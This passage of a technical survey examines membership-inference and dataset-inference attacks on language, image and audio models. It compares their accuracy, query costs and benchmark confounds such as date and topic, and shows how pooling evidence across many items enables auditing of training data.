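An attacker can also test whether a model recognizes a text. *DE-COP* (2024) presents the true passage alongside three paraphrases and asks the model which is the original. The attacker repeats the question with the four options in all 24 possible orders. The score is the share of answers that pick the true passage, which would be 25% for random guessing. Each passage appears six times in each position, so a preference for option A does not raise the score. After these 24 queries, the attacker would need new paraphrases to get new evidence, because further queries would repeat earlier questions.

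The original study targeted whole books and reported an average improvement of 9.6% over the best competing method on open models. People did poorly at the same task, which suggests that the true passages were not obvious from their style.

Results for single passages vary. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to 600 BookMIA passages and reports identification scores between 58 and 63 out of 100 on GPT-3.5. Hallinan and colleagues used a different model to write the paraphrases and measured AUCs of 0.84 and 0.85 on the two GPT-3.5 Turbo versions, but 0.68 on GPT-3.5 Instruct. On LLaMA, the method performed close to chance. They suspect that weaker models cannot answer such questions reliably, which would make a wrong answer weak evidence about membership.

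*Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about facts instead of wording. GPT-4 writes four multiple-choice questions about each item, such as which country a comic comes from or who wrote a security report. If the target model answers at least two correctly, the attack labels the item as a member. The average AUC across six models and four datasets was 0.873.

This figure is not comparable with results on ordinary training data, because Chen and colleagues fine-tuned every target model on the members, meaning they trained it further on a small, chosen dataset. They trained the open models on that dataset for 100 passes, or 200 in one case. A model is much more likely to have memorized a record it was trained on 100 times just before the test than one it was trained on once among billions of others. Hallinan and colleagues also found fine-tuning data easier to detect.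 Their attack had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.85 on the data used to fine-tune one family of LLaMA models, although the members and non-members came from different datasets.

Chen and colleagues used four questions in every test. They varied the difficulty of the questions and found that more complex wording lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.72 on one model. A model that knows nothing and guesses among four options would get at least two of four questions right 26% of the time, so the attack would flag about a quarter of such non-members. If the attack asked 20 questions and still required half to be correct, this would fall to 1.4%. However, an item may not contain enough facts for 20 different questions. Each security report in the test has only a title, which the question has to mention, and four other fields. Some facts can also be guessed from the title, and asking about them again would not help.

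### What the attacks cost

The attacks differ greatly in how many calls they make. The figures below are for one 32-word text, with 50 continuations for n-gram coverage and 100 samples per word for SimMIA and WPMIA.

| Attack | Calls to the target model |
|---|---|
| PopQuiz | 4 |
| SaMIA | 10 |
| DE-COP | 24 |
| N-gram coverage | 50 |
| SimMIA | 6,200 |
| WPMIA | 9,600 |

WPMIA draws 100 samples for each of 32 words in each of 3 contexts, or 9,600 samples in total. SimMIA starts from the second word and uses two contexts. PopQuiz and DE-COP also need another language model to write the questions or paraphrases. An attack that makes few calls can still process many tokens, as DE-COP does because each of its questions contains four versions of the passage. Hallinan and colleagues estimate that DE-COP processes about twice as many tokens as their own attack with 50 continuations. In their tests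 on LLaMA, DE-COP took 2.6 times as long.

Counting only generated tokens, as in the comparison above, understates the resources needed to sample one word at a time. Each WPMIA call returns one word, but two-thirds of the calls also send a block of seven example texts. If those texts are also 32 words long, the 9,600 calls contain about 1.6 million words of input, compared with 800 words for n-gram coverage. An attacker could run n-gram coverage on 192 texts with the same number of calls.

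Prices have limited the tests on commercial models. Niu and colleagues reduced WPMIA to ten samples per word, which still required about 237,000 requests for each model. The requests cost $267 for GPT-5-Chat, $241 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $78 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, or about a dollar per text for the first two and a third of a dollar for Gemini. Using 100 samples per word would have cost roughly ten times as much.

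### Results on commercial models

Yi and Li built WikiMIA-25, a benchmark for recent models that uses Wikipedia events from 2015 and 2016 as members and events from March to September 2025 as non-members. To save money, they tested commercial models on only 120 member and 120 non-member texts, each 32 words long, and took ten samples per word. Chat models do not normally continue a text, so the attacker has to instruct them to return only the next word.

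An experiment with SimMIA shows how much accuracy an attacker loses by seeing only text. On GPT-4.1-mini, SimMIA had an AUC of 0.853 from text alone. Knowing how the service divides text into tokens raised it to 0.870, and adding the probabilities of the sampled tokens raised it to 0.937. The probabilities replace the rough frequencies that an attacker gets from ten samples, so much of the last gain probably comes from removing query noise. If so, more samples should bring a text-only attacker closer to 0.937. Even with the probabilities, the scores of some members and non-members overlapped, as expected from the ceiling in the two-noise model.

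The next table compares AUCs on three commercial models from 2025. Niu and colleagues reran both versions of SimMIA alongside their own attack, also with ten samples per word.

| Attack | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaMIA | 0.626 | 0.570 | 0.657 |
| SimMIA, Yi and Li | 0.867 | 0.754 | 0.757 |
| SimMIA, rerun | 0.605 | 0.741 | 0.833 |
| SimMIA with exact matches, Yi and Li | 0.808 | 0.774 | 0.902 |
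| SimMIA with exact matches, rerun | 0.657 | 0.757 | 0.906 |
| WPMIA | 0.663 | 0.782 | 0.910 |

At a 5% false-positive rate, WPMIA identified 67% of members on GPT-5-Chat, 37% on Gemini and 22% on Claude. With so few texts, the threshold for these rates depends on the five or six highest-scoring non-members. WikiMIA-25 also seems to be an easy benchmark. On Pythia 6.9B, WPMIA reached 0.89 on WikiMIA-25 with ten samples per word, compared with 0.68 on WikiMIA. A plausible reason is that the dates of members and non-members are further apart in WikiMIA-25.

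Hallinan and colleagues had earlier tested n-gram coverage on a similar benchmark with non-members from 2024, and obtained AUCs of 0.84 on GPT-4 Turbo and 0.83 on GPT-4o. Both AUCs were below 0.60 on a harder benchmark built from old and new versions of the same articles.

The two papers report fairly similar results for Gemini but not for Claude, where SimMIA's AUC was 0.867 in Yi and Li's test and 0.605 in the rerun. The small number of texts cannot explain this gap. With just over 110 texts in each group, the standard error of an AUC in this range is about 0.02 to 0.04, so the gap is almost six times the standard error of the difference. Partial credit for similar words is not the main cause either, because the exact-match version's AUC also fell, from 0.808 to 0.657.

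A different block of non-members could explain part of the gap, given how much this choice affected SimMIA on Pythia. But randomly chosen blocks changed the AUC on Pythia by only a few hundredths between runs, and the effect on Claude would have to be much larger to explain the gap. The service may also have changed between the two tests, or the researchers may have used different sampling settings. Yi and Li specified a dated version of Claude, while Niu and colleagues give only the model's name. SaMIA uses no block, so its results could have helped to distinguish between these explanations, but they are identical to the last digit in the two papers. Fresh samples would be very unlikely to produce identical results, so Niu and colleagues probably reused the earlier figures.

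Results can also vary within one paper. Yi and Li report an AUC of 0.757 for SimMIA on GPT-5-Chat in their main comparison and 0.820 in the experiment on token probabilities, both from text alone. This difference is larger than WPMIA's lead over the exact-match version of SimMIA on any of the three models, so it is still unclear which attack works better on commercial services. Running both scoring programs on the same saved answers would show whether the disagreement about Claude comes from the scoring or the answers.

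## Tests that separate membership from date and topic

High scores on WikiMIA and its successors, such as WPMIA's AUC of 0.91 on GPT-5-Chat, may show only that an attack can tell old articles from new ones.

An attack can separate documents by date without looking for dates. Suppose a model was trained on hundreds of news reports about the 2016 Olympics but never on a certain Wikipedia article about them. It can still predict much of that article, including the athletes' names, but it can't do the same for an article about an event that happened after its training ended. Both articles are non-members, yet the older one gets a higher membership score. Date is therefore a confound when a test's members and non-members come from different periods, because it changes the score independently of membership.

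### Guessing membership without the model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured how well such differences alone separate members from non-members. They built "blind" attacks, which examine the candidate texts and never query a model. The simplest extracts the dates mentioned in a text and guesses "member" if they all fall before a cutoff. Another trains a classifier on 80% of the labelled texts to learn which words are more common in members, then classifies the remaining 20%. A third looks for rare words and phrases that occur almost only in members.

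The blind attacks beat the best published results on all eight benchmarks tested, six of which appear below.

| Benchmark | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True-positive rate at a 5% false-positive rate | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Wikipedia before and after a training cutoff | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Scientific preprints one month apart | True-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate | 2.5% | 2.7% |
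| LAION-MI (captioned images) | True-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | True-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate | 18.8% | 55.1% |

On WikiMIA, checking dates alone identified 52.3% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. WPMIA, which needs thousands of calls per text, identified fewer than 30% at the same false-positive rate on 32-word texts.

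Careful matching did not remove the problem. A 2024 review led by Matthieu Meeus also noted the difference in dates. To avoid it, as Das and colleagues recount, the review compared preprints from February 2023, just before a training set's cutoff, with preprints from March 2023, just after it. Attacks then did poorly, but the blind search for rare words still did slightly better than the best of them. Research topics can change within a month. The March papers were about 25 times as likely as the February papers to contain the term "GPT-4" or a label used in submissions to a computer vision conference.

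The members and non-members in the Gutenberg benchmark were all books published between 1850 and 1910. However, the website added the non-members later, after changing the format of its prefaces. Links that used to end in ".htm" now ended in ".html". With all formatting removed, the blind attack still identified 16.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

Das and colleagues conclude that we can learn nothing from the existing evaluations about what models leak. The blind classifiers had an advantage over most membership attacks because they learned from labelled examples of members and non-members, so their success doesn't prove that the attacks detect only dates and topics. But a high score on one of these benchmarks is not, by itself, evidence that an attack detects membership. The evidence is somewhat stronger on BookMIA, where the blind classifier's AUC fell to 0.80 when no author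 appeared in both the training and test parts, while N-gram coverage reached 0.91 on one GPT-3.5 model. N-gram coverage also relies on runs of exact wording, which a model is unlikely to produce from knowledge of the period alone.

### Two versions of the same article

A benchmark can reduce differences in topic by using the same articles for members and non-members. Hallinan and colleagues built WikiMIA-2024 Hard from Wikipedia articles that existed at the end of 2016 and were edited in 2024 or later. The old version of each article's summary counts as a member and the latest version as a non-member. They kept only pairs that differed by at least a set number of edits and whose lengths were within 20% of each other.

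The table compares AUCs on this benchmark with those on WikiMIA-24, which uses different articles for the two groups.

| Model and attack | WikiMIA-24 | WikiMIA-2024 Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, n-gram coverage | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, n-gram coverage | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct, n-gram coverage | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA 65B, n-gram coverage | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA 65B, loss | 0.74 | 0.57 |

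The choice of benchmark can change which model seems more vulnerable. GPT-4o seems much more vulnerable than the GPT-3.5 models on WikiMIA-24, but less vulnerable than them on the harder benchmark. Hallinan and colleagues conclude that newer models such as GPT-4o are more robust to membership inference, but only the results on the harder benchmark support this.

The fall from 0.83 to 0.55 suggests that much of the higher score came from date and topic, but the lower score may understate how well the attack works. GPT-4o's training data run to late 2023, so they probably include a fairly recent version of each article. That version may share more text with the 2024 "non-member" than with the 2016 "member", which would make some of the labels nearly reversed. It is also unclear why the score for n-gram coverage fell so much on GPT-4o but not at all on LLaMA 65B.

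Hallinan and colleagues used date-based benchmarks despite knowing the problem with them. They argue that few other benchmarks work for closed models, whose developers do not disclose the training data, and that a flawed comparison is better than none. This is reasonable for a rough comparison of attacks, although an attack could still rank first because it better detects old topics. But their argument does not justify treating the AUC as the accuracy an auditor could expect when checking articles all from the same period.

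### Why more queries do not remove a confound

Averaging over more queries cannot correct for a confound, because an old article's familiar topic raises its score on every query. In the two-noise model, suppose that the target model was trained on none of the test articles, but old articles still score 1 higher on average than new ones. With the earlier values of τ = 1 and σ = 3, the AUC rises with the number of queries exactly as it did for a membership shift of 1, so the shape of the curve does not distinguish an attack that detects membership from one that detects the confound.

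More queries also make a wrong verdict more consistent. For example, suppose a typical old article that the model never trained on has a long-run average score of 1, and the threshold is 0.5, halfway between the two groups. Averaging over more queries tends to bring the article's score closer to 1, so the test more consistently misclassifies it as training data.

| Queries | Chance of wrongly labelling the article a member |
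|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 10 | 70% |
| 100 | 95% |

An auditor who repeated the hundred-query test several times would nearly always get the same answer and might take that for confirmation.

In practice, a benchmark score probably reflects both membership and date. If membership contributes 0.3 to the gap between the groups and date contributes 0.7, the AUC on the benchmark still approaches 0.76. On old members and equally old non-members, it would level off at 0.58.

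The curves for text-only attacks all use members and non-members from different periods, because those for SaMIA and WPMIA come from WikiMIA and the one for n-gram coverage comes from BookMIA. They show how many samples it takes to measure each score precisely, but not how much of the improvement comes from better detection of membership.

### Random splits

The cleanest remedy is to split a collection at random before training, so that members and non-members differ only by chance. The Pile, a public collection of text, has an official test set of this kind, and the Pythia models trained on its training set. Das and colleagues also recommend DataComp-LM, whose developers trained models on random samples of a much larger pool of web text. If the developers filtered the training sample, Das and colleagues add, researchers must apply the same filter to the non-members.

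Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five attacks on Pythia models using random splits of the Pile. All five had access to the models' probabilities, yet most results were close to guessing. On the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the loss attack had an AUC of 0.513 on the whole Pile. The best attack, which subtracts the loss of another language model, reached 0.558. No attack exceeded 0.6 except on computer code from GitHub.

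These results also limit what text-only attackers can achieve with the same scores. An attacker who estimated the loss by sampling words from this model would only approach an AUC of 0.513 with more samples. One of the five attacks also queried the model with slightly altered copies of each text and compared their average loss with the original's, but its AUC was only 0.511.

Duan and colleagues give two main reasons why membership is hard to detect. The first is that developers train large language models on huge collections of text and usually pass over them only about once, which leaves little trace of most texts. In a separate set of models, attack performance rose steadily with the number of training passes. The second reason is that members and non-members share a lot of wording. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia non-member also occurred in the training data,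 as did 76.9% of those in a GitHub non-member.

Such overlap makes membership hard to define. When Duan and colleagues changed a tiny fraction of the words in member texts, the attacks labelled the altered texts as non-members, often with more confidence than they labelled real non-members. The label is strictly correct, but if the original contained someone's medical history, the altered copy would reveal almost as much, and an auditor would want to know that the model had trained on the original.

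Duan and colleagues also tested non-members that shared at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data. This filter makes the labels clearer but brings back a confound, because it removes the most ordinary non-members but keeps the ordinary members. Yi and Li appear to have used this filtered version of MIMIR, Duan and colleagues' benchmark built from the Pile. On Wikipedia text and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, they report an AUC of 0.664 for the plain loss attack, compared with 0.514 on the unfiltered split. Some of SimMIA's average of 0.70 on MIMIR may therefore reflect how unusual the non-members are.

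N-gram coverage did little better than guessing on a random split. With 50 continuations per text, Hallinan and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.53 to 0.54 on four Pythia models. The test used 1,800 texts, which gives a standard error of about 0.014, so the attack may have detected a weak membership signal. DE-COP's AUC was 0.50 on all four models.

### Attacks with many reference models

Weak results on random splits could mean that training leaves little trace, or that the attacks are poor at finding it. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) tests these explanations with the shadow-model method of Carlini and colleagues, which compares the target model's loss on a text with the losses of reference models trained with and without that text. The researchers trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters,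 on random samples of web text.

For models trained in a single pass over the usual amount of text for their size, the attack's AUCs ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Training thus leaves a trace that a strong attack can detect, but even this attack, which costs far more than most outsiders could afford, remains unreliable.

More passes made the attack stronger, raising the AUC on a model with 140 million parameters from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Another model of this size had an AUC of 0.678 after one pass, probably because the researchers trained it with a very different learning rate (the size of each weight update). Across training sets of different sizes, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and was below 0.7 for both the smallest and the largest sets.

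The researchers then tested whether the attack would classify a given text the same way after the model was retrained. They trained a model with 302 million parameters 127 times on the same set of about 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed that sets their order. This is far less text than a model of that size would normally get, which makes membership easier to detect. They attacked every version using the same 128 reference models.

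The AUC hardly changed, at 0.752 with a standard deviation of 0.007, but many individual verdicts did. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 2% of non-members, the verdicts for 18.4% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, with roughly 41% to 59% of the 127 models leading to the verdict "member". For 39.8% of members, including that 18.4%, more than a quarter of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict. A stricter threshold did not solve the problem, since about 42% of the members correctly identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1% had verdicts this unstable.

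One likely cause is training order. Models tend to retain a stronger trace of texts they processed late in training, so the same text may be detectable in one version of a model but not in another.

Repeated queries cannot reveal this instability, because the attack uses exact probabilities and gives the same verdict every time it is run on the same finished model. The instability means that many correct identifications depend on chance during training, so a claimant has less reason to trust any one of them than the AUC suggests. It does not mean that the attack flags more non-members than intended, since the researchers set each threshold on known non-members and only 0.03% of these had coin-flip verdicts at the 2% level.

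*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* also compares membership inference with extraction. Among the 1,000 texts most vulnerable to the membership attack on a 140-million-parameter model, a text's vulnerability did not correlate with how easily the standard extraction test could get the model to reproduce it.

### Marker texts and synthetic data

Researchers who control the training can also add a randomly chosen subset of marker texts, often called canaries, to the training data. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) used markers to study an attacker who cannot query the model and sees only a published collection of its output. This situation arises when an organization trains a model on private text and releases synthetic text instead of the original.

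In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model, on film reviews or news articles. They added several copies of about half of 1,000 markers to the training data. The model then generated as many synthetic records as there were real ones. The attacker counts how often each pair of neighbouring words occurs in the synthetic text and uses the counts to estimate the probability of each marker. The attacker then divides this estimate by the average estimate from four reference models to get the membership score. Each generated record counts as a query, but the attacker can use the same records to test all 1,000 markers.

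The table gives AUCs for markers inserted 12 times. "Ordinary" markers are real reviews or articles held back from the dataset, and "unusual" ones are improbable texts written by a language model.

| Marker texts | Attacker sees the model's probabilities | Attacker sees only synthetic text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary film reviews | 0.911 | 0.741 |
| Unusual text among film reviews | 0.999 | 0.620 |
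| Ordinary news articles | 0.993 | 0.676 |
| Unusual text among news articles | 0.996 | 0.654 |

Synthetic text leaks membership, but much less than the model does. Meeus and colleagues estimate that a marker needs 8 to 16 times as many copies in the training data to be as detectable from synthetic text as from the model's probabilities.

The leak consists of many small changes in word frequency and hardly any copying. In one test with 50-word markers, an average of 29.6 of a marker's word pairs appeared somewhere in the synthetic reviews if the model had trained on that marker, compared with 28.0 if it had not. Eight-word sequences from the markers almost never appeared in either case. Scoring a marker by its 25 most similar synthetic texts worked less well than counting word pairs, with an AUC of at most 0.60 for ordinary film reviews. When near-copies are this rare, pooling weak evidence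 from all the outputs works better than looking for the closest matches.

More synthetic text would make the word counts more precise, but it could not give this attacker an advantage over one with access to the model. Meeus and colleagues point out that an attacker with that access can generate the same kind of text. The sampling method may also keep a marker's rarest words out of the synthetic text, because at each step the model chose only from the most likely tokens, which together made up about 95% of the probability.

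The best marker depends on the attacker's access. When the attacker had access to the model's probabilities, the AUC rose steadily as markers became less probable under the model. When the attacker had only synthetic text, the AUC rose at first and then fell towards 0.5, because a model prompted for a film review rarely writes anything like a string of random words, even if it has memorized one. Meeus and colleagues therefore combined an ordinary opening with an improbable ending. With 16 copies of each marker, the AUC for film reviews was 0.673 for entirely artificial markers, 0.741 for wholly ordinary reviews, and 0.760 for markers that began with 30 ordinary words. An auditor who used only random strings as markers could wrongly conclude that the synthetic data were safe to publish.

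These experiments measure a bad case for privacy, since the markers appear many times and the attacker knows the rest of the private data. But random assignment rules out systematic differences in date or topic, so an AUC well above 0.5 must come from training.

### Fine-tuning data without random assignment

Hallinan and colleagues attacked fine-tuning data that had no such random assignment. Their targets were the Tülu models, versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Tülu's developers had considered many instruction datasets and trained on a selection of them. Hallinan and colleagues used texts from the chosen datasets as members and texts from the rejected ones as non-members. Across seven models, n-gram coverage had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.85, and a variant that combines several minimum run lengths reached 0.86. The loss attack did better, with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.92.

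Fine-tuning probably leaves a stronger trace than a single pass over a huge collection, but these figures cannot show how much stronger. The chosen and rejected datasets may differ in style, subject and the kind of answer they ask for, and some kinds of answer are easier to predict than others. Hallinan and colleagues also tried subtracting the loss of a reference model, which reduced the AUC to between 0.54 and 0.68. This result doesn't isolate the effect of membership either, because the reference was the smallest Tülu model in the same series and was trained on the same data. The subtraction therefore removes part of the membership trace along with the differences between datasets.

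A better check would be to run the same attack on the LLaMA models before fine-tuning. If the chosen datasets also scored higher on those models, fine-tuning could not explain that part of the gap.

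## Combining evidence from many records of one collection

When members and non-members are split at random, most attacks on single texts do little better than guessing, and more queries about the same text cannot remove its record-level noise. An investigator who has a whole book, a photo archive or one user's uploads can also average over items, which reduces that noise. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on finding test questions in training data, calls this "a different and much easier statistical problem".

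In the two-noise model, suppose that the investigator sends n queries about each of m items. The variance of the collection's average score is then

(τ² + σ²/n) / m.

With the earlier values (δ = 1, τ = 1 and σ = 3), a hundred queries about one item give an AUC of 0.75, while one query about each of a hundred items gives an AUC of 0.99 for telling member collections from non-member collections. For a fixed total of N queries, with n queries per item, the variance is (nτ² + σ²)/N, which is smallest when n = 1. An investigator should therefore query every available item once before repeating any.

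### The number of items needed

Dataset inference compares the scores of the suspected items with those of items that the model cannot have trained on. Let d be the difference between the average scores of members and non-members, measured in standard deviations of a single item's score. With m items in each group, the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of √(2/m) in the same units.

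Suppose the test should wrongly accuse only 1% of the time and detect real use 80% of the time. Random differences exceed 2.33 standard errors 1% of the time, so that is the threshold. For four in five real differences to pass it, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 3.17 in total. This gives

m = 2 × 3.17² / d².

An AUC of 0.55 corresponds to a gap of about 0.18 standard deviations, so the test needs about 640 suspected items and 640 comparison items.

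| AUC for one item | Gap in standard deviations | Items needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.035 | 16,000 |
| 0.53 | 0.11 | 1,800 |
| 0.55 | 0.18 | 640 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 160 |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 37 |

Niu and colleagues paid about a dollar per text to test GPT-5-Chat, so scoring 1,280 texts at that rate would cost about $1,300. If the developer used only some of the suspected items, the gap shrinks in proportion to the fraction used, and the number of items needed grows with the inverse square of that fraction. If half were used, the test would need about 2,560 items instead of 640.

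The formula assumes that the scores within each group are independent. Passages from one book share an author, a subject and a vocabulary, so their scores tend to be high or low together. If every pair of passages has a correlation of r, then m passages are worth only

m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.01, 640 passages are worth 87, and no number of passages is worth more than 100. The same thing happens with neighbouring SNPs in genetic studies. An investigator who ignores the correlation will also make too many false accusations. If both groups are correlated in this way, the true standard error is 2.7 times the assumed one, and a test designed to accuse wrongly 1% of the time does so about 20% of the time. A thousand articles on different subjects are therefore much better evidence than a thousand passages from one novel.

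### From bundles of images to collections of text

*Performing Co-Membership Attacks Against Deep Generative Models* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to image generators. The attacker knows that a bundle of images was either entirely in the training data or entirely absent from it, as might be true of the photos on one person's phone. A generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The attacker trains a small network to find the numbers that make the generator reproduce a target image as closely as possible, and uses the remaining error as the score. For a bundle, the attacker trains one network on all the images and uses its average error.

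Liu and colleagues tested generators trained on 60,000 handwritten digits, using other digits from the same dataset as non-members. For a GAN, the AUC rose from 0.45 with one image to 0.60 with 16 and 0.92 with 64. For a VAE, it rose from 0.53 to 0.70 and 0.94. Averaging separate scores could not turn an AUC of 0.45 into 0.92. They attribute the increase to the shared network, which combines information from all the images in a bundle. Chance may also have contributed, because the test's 512 members and 512 non-members make only eight bundles of 64 each. As a rough guide, they estimate that a generator needs about 1,000n training images to resist attacks with bundles of n images.

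Hilprecht and colleagues considered a regulator who receives two sets of 100 images and knows that exactly one set comes from the training data. The regulator scores all 200 images, takes the 100 with the highest scores and chooses the set that contains more of them. The table gives results for VAEs trained on handwritten digits, using the Monte Carlo score that counts nearby generated images. The expected values assume that the images' scores are independent.

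| Training images | Accuracy for one image | Accuracy for a set of 100 | Expected for a set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 59.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 12,000 | 57.1% | 94.8% | 98% |
| 24,000 | 50.8% | 57.5% | 59% |

The measured accuracies of pooling are close to those theory predicts. As predicted, pooling a hundred images fails when each image's score is almost useless. Against a GAN trained on 6,000 digits, the regulator chose the correct set about 75% of the time. A real audit is harder because the model may have been trained on neither set.

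Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, brought pooling to language models and allowed for that possibility. The investigator supplies suspected texts and comparison texts, and divides each group into two halves. The method then has three steps:

1. Compute 52 membership scores for every text from the model's probabilities.
2. On one half of each group, fit a linear regression to learn which combination of scores best separates suspected texts from comparison texts.
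3. On the other half, use a t-test to check whether the combined scores of the two groups differ by more than chance would explain.

Using separate halves prevents chance patterns in the regression from counting as evidence. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the model trained on neither group. Maini and colleagues combined many scores because none worked on every kind of text. For example, a score that compared results before and after replacing words with synonyms worked well on philosophy papers but did worse than guessing on medical abstracts.

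They tested Pythia models on 20 parts of the Pile, with up to 1,000 texts per group. On the 12-billion-parameter model, the p-value was below their threshold of 0.1 for every part, and about 100 texts were enough for more than half of the parts. To check for false positives, they compared two groups of 500 held-back texts from each part, and the p-value stayed above 0.1 every time. This threshold is stricter than a threshold of 0.1 on a single test, because each reported value combines the p-values from ten random divisions of the texts. The combined value is below 0.1 only if those ten p-values average about 0.01 or less.

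In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to measure AUC at four scales, because p-values do not show how well it ranks member collections above non-member ones. The results below are for Pythia 6.9B on parts of the Pile.

| Unit tested | arXiv papers | Wikipedia | Hacker News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Paragraph (up to 2,048 tokens) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
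| Document | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Collection of 500 documents | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

Five hundred independent scores with the paragraph-level AUCs would give 0.94, 0.90 and 0.73, close to the values in the bottom row. So each document seems to count as roughly one independent item, however many paragraphs it has.

The collection results are less certain than they look. The Pile's held-out data contains only about 4,800 arXiv papers, enough for nine separate collections of 500, so Puerto and colleagues drew 1,000 overlapping collections. If the available non-members happen to be unusual, all the collections drawn from them will be too. Across five runs, the standard deviation of the AUC was 0.03 for arXiv, 0.13 for Wikipedia and 0.34 for Hacker News.

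Pooling did not help on every dataset. For 500 documents, the AUC was 0.50 on GitHub code and 0.55 on legal texts. Puerto and colleagues conclude that pooling is worthwhile only if the paragraph-level AUC exceeds 0.51. The formula has no such cutoff, but at 0.51 it requires about 16,000 items, far more than the largest collections they tested.

Membership inference on fine-tuning data needed much smaller collections. For a model fine-tuned on question-answering datasets, the AUC was 0.79 for one question and 0.99 for a set of 20.

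### Results for images, audio and text-only access

In *CDI*, Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2024) developed dataset inference for diffusion models. They tested eight models on which existing attacks identified at most 5.6% of single images at a 1% false-positive rate. Their method trains a classifier to combine the scores from those attacks with three new ones. One of the new scores measures how well the model restores the most influential parts of an image after they are replaced with noise. A t-test then compares the suspected images with unpublished ones at the 1% level.

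The test needed from 70 suspected images, for a model trained on 80,000 captioned pictures, to 6,000, for one trained on 1.28 million photographs. Some of the scores require the model's weights. With only the model's noise predictions, the test needed about a third more images on average. For some models, it still worked when more than half of the suspected images were non-members, if the set was large.

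Dubiński and colleagues also tried judging each set by its highest-scoring image. With 1,000 images per set and a 1% false-positive rate, this method identified between 0% and 33% of member sets, depending on the model, while the t-test identified between 25% and 100%. Membership shifts scores slightly across many images, and an average captures that shift better than a maximum does.

The false-positive check used 10,000 non-members as the suspected images. The average p-value was between 0.38 and 0.40 for every model, compared with 10⁻⁶ or less for members. A perfectly calibrated test would average 0.5, so the result is reassuring but not ideal. The rate of false accusations is the share of the 1,000 runs that fell below the 1% threshold, which can't be determined from the average.

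Proboszcz and colleagues applied similar tests to audio generators in December 2025, again at the 1% level. They looked for the smallest number of recordings that gave an average p-value of 0.01 or less, which is almost the same standard as 80% power. The table compares their results with the sample-size formula's predictions from the best single-recording AUC.

| Model | Recordings predicted | Recordings needed |
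|---|---|---|
| AudioGen | 560 | 900 |
| FIGARO | 5,700 | 300 |
| AudioLDM2 | 680 | 300 |
| TANGO | 35 | 20 |

Three of the predictions are within a factor of about two, but FIGARO needed far fewer recordings than predicted. Combining several scores should reduce the number needed, but none of the six scores tried on FIGARO had an AUC above 0.52, and even six independent scores of that strength would need more than 900 recordings. The gap might have arisen because a few extreme scores shifted the average without much affecting the AUC, or because the two groups differed in something other than membership. The comparison recordings came from each dataset's own test split, but Proboszcz and colleagues don't report a test of one non-member group against another, which could have helped settle the question.

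They point out that most individual artists own too few recordings for such a test, although media companies own enough. An artist could cut songs into short clips like those in the tests, but clips from one song would be correlated, so they would provide less evidence than the same number of separate recordings.

All of these tests on images and audio need more than the finished output. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for language models that uses only text answers. It targets datasets of questions with reference answers, of the kind developers use for fine-tuning. In one trial, GPT-3.5 Turbo closely matched 1,490 of about 9,200 reference answers after fine-tuning on one such dataset. The original model, which had not trained on the dataset, already matched 620. Counting matches therefore proves little unless the investigator knows how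 many to expect without such training.

To test whether a model trained on a dataset, Zhou and colleagues take five open models that have not trained on it and fine-tune a copy of each on the dataset. They keep only the questions for which fine-tuning moved all five models' answers much closer to the reference answer. They then ask the suspected model each of these questions three times and keep the answer that is closest to the fine-tuned copies' answers relative to the originals'. A question counts as evidence of training if, for all five pairs, that answer is clearly closer to the fine-tuned copy's answer than to the original's. If more than half of the questions count, they conclude that the suspected model trained on the dataset.

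The experiments covered four datasets, each with 15,000 to 50,000 questions before selection. For each dataset, the method correctly classified all 20 models that had trained on it and all 20 that had trained on unrelated data. Without question selection, the method classified every model as not having trained on the dataset.

A harder test for false positives used models fine-tuned on the other half of the same dataset. The method wrongly flagged 5 of 100 such models. All five errors were on two of the four datasets, where the error rates among models collected from the web were 10% and 15%. Zhou and colleagues report that adding more varied reference models corrected these errors. The method does not produce a p-value, so an investigator cannot choose a stricter false-positive rate in advance. It also becomes unreliable if a developer trained on less than half of the dataset.

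A baseline for comparison applied an existing text-only attack to each item in a dataset and took a majority vote of the results. It classified only 43% to 73% of the models correctly. A majority vote over thousands of items can give a confident wrong answer when the threshold for single items is even slightly too low or too high.

### When the comparison items differ

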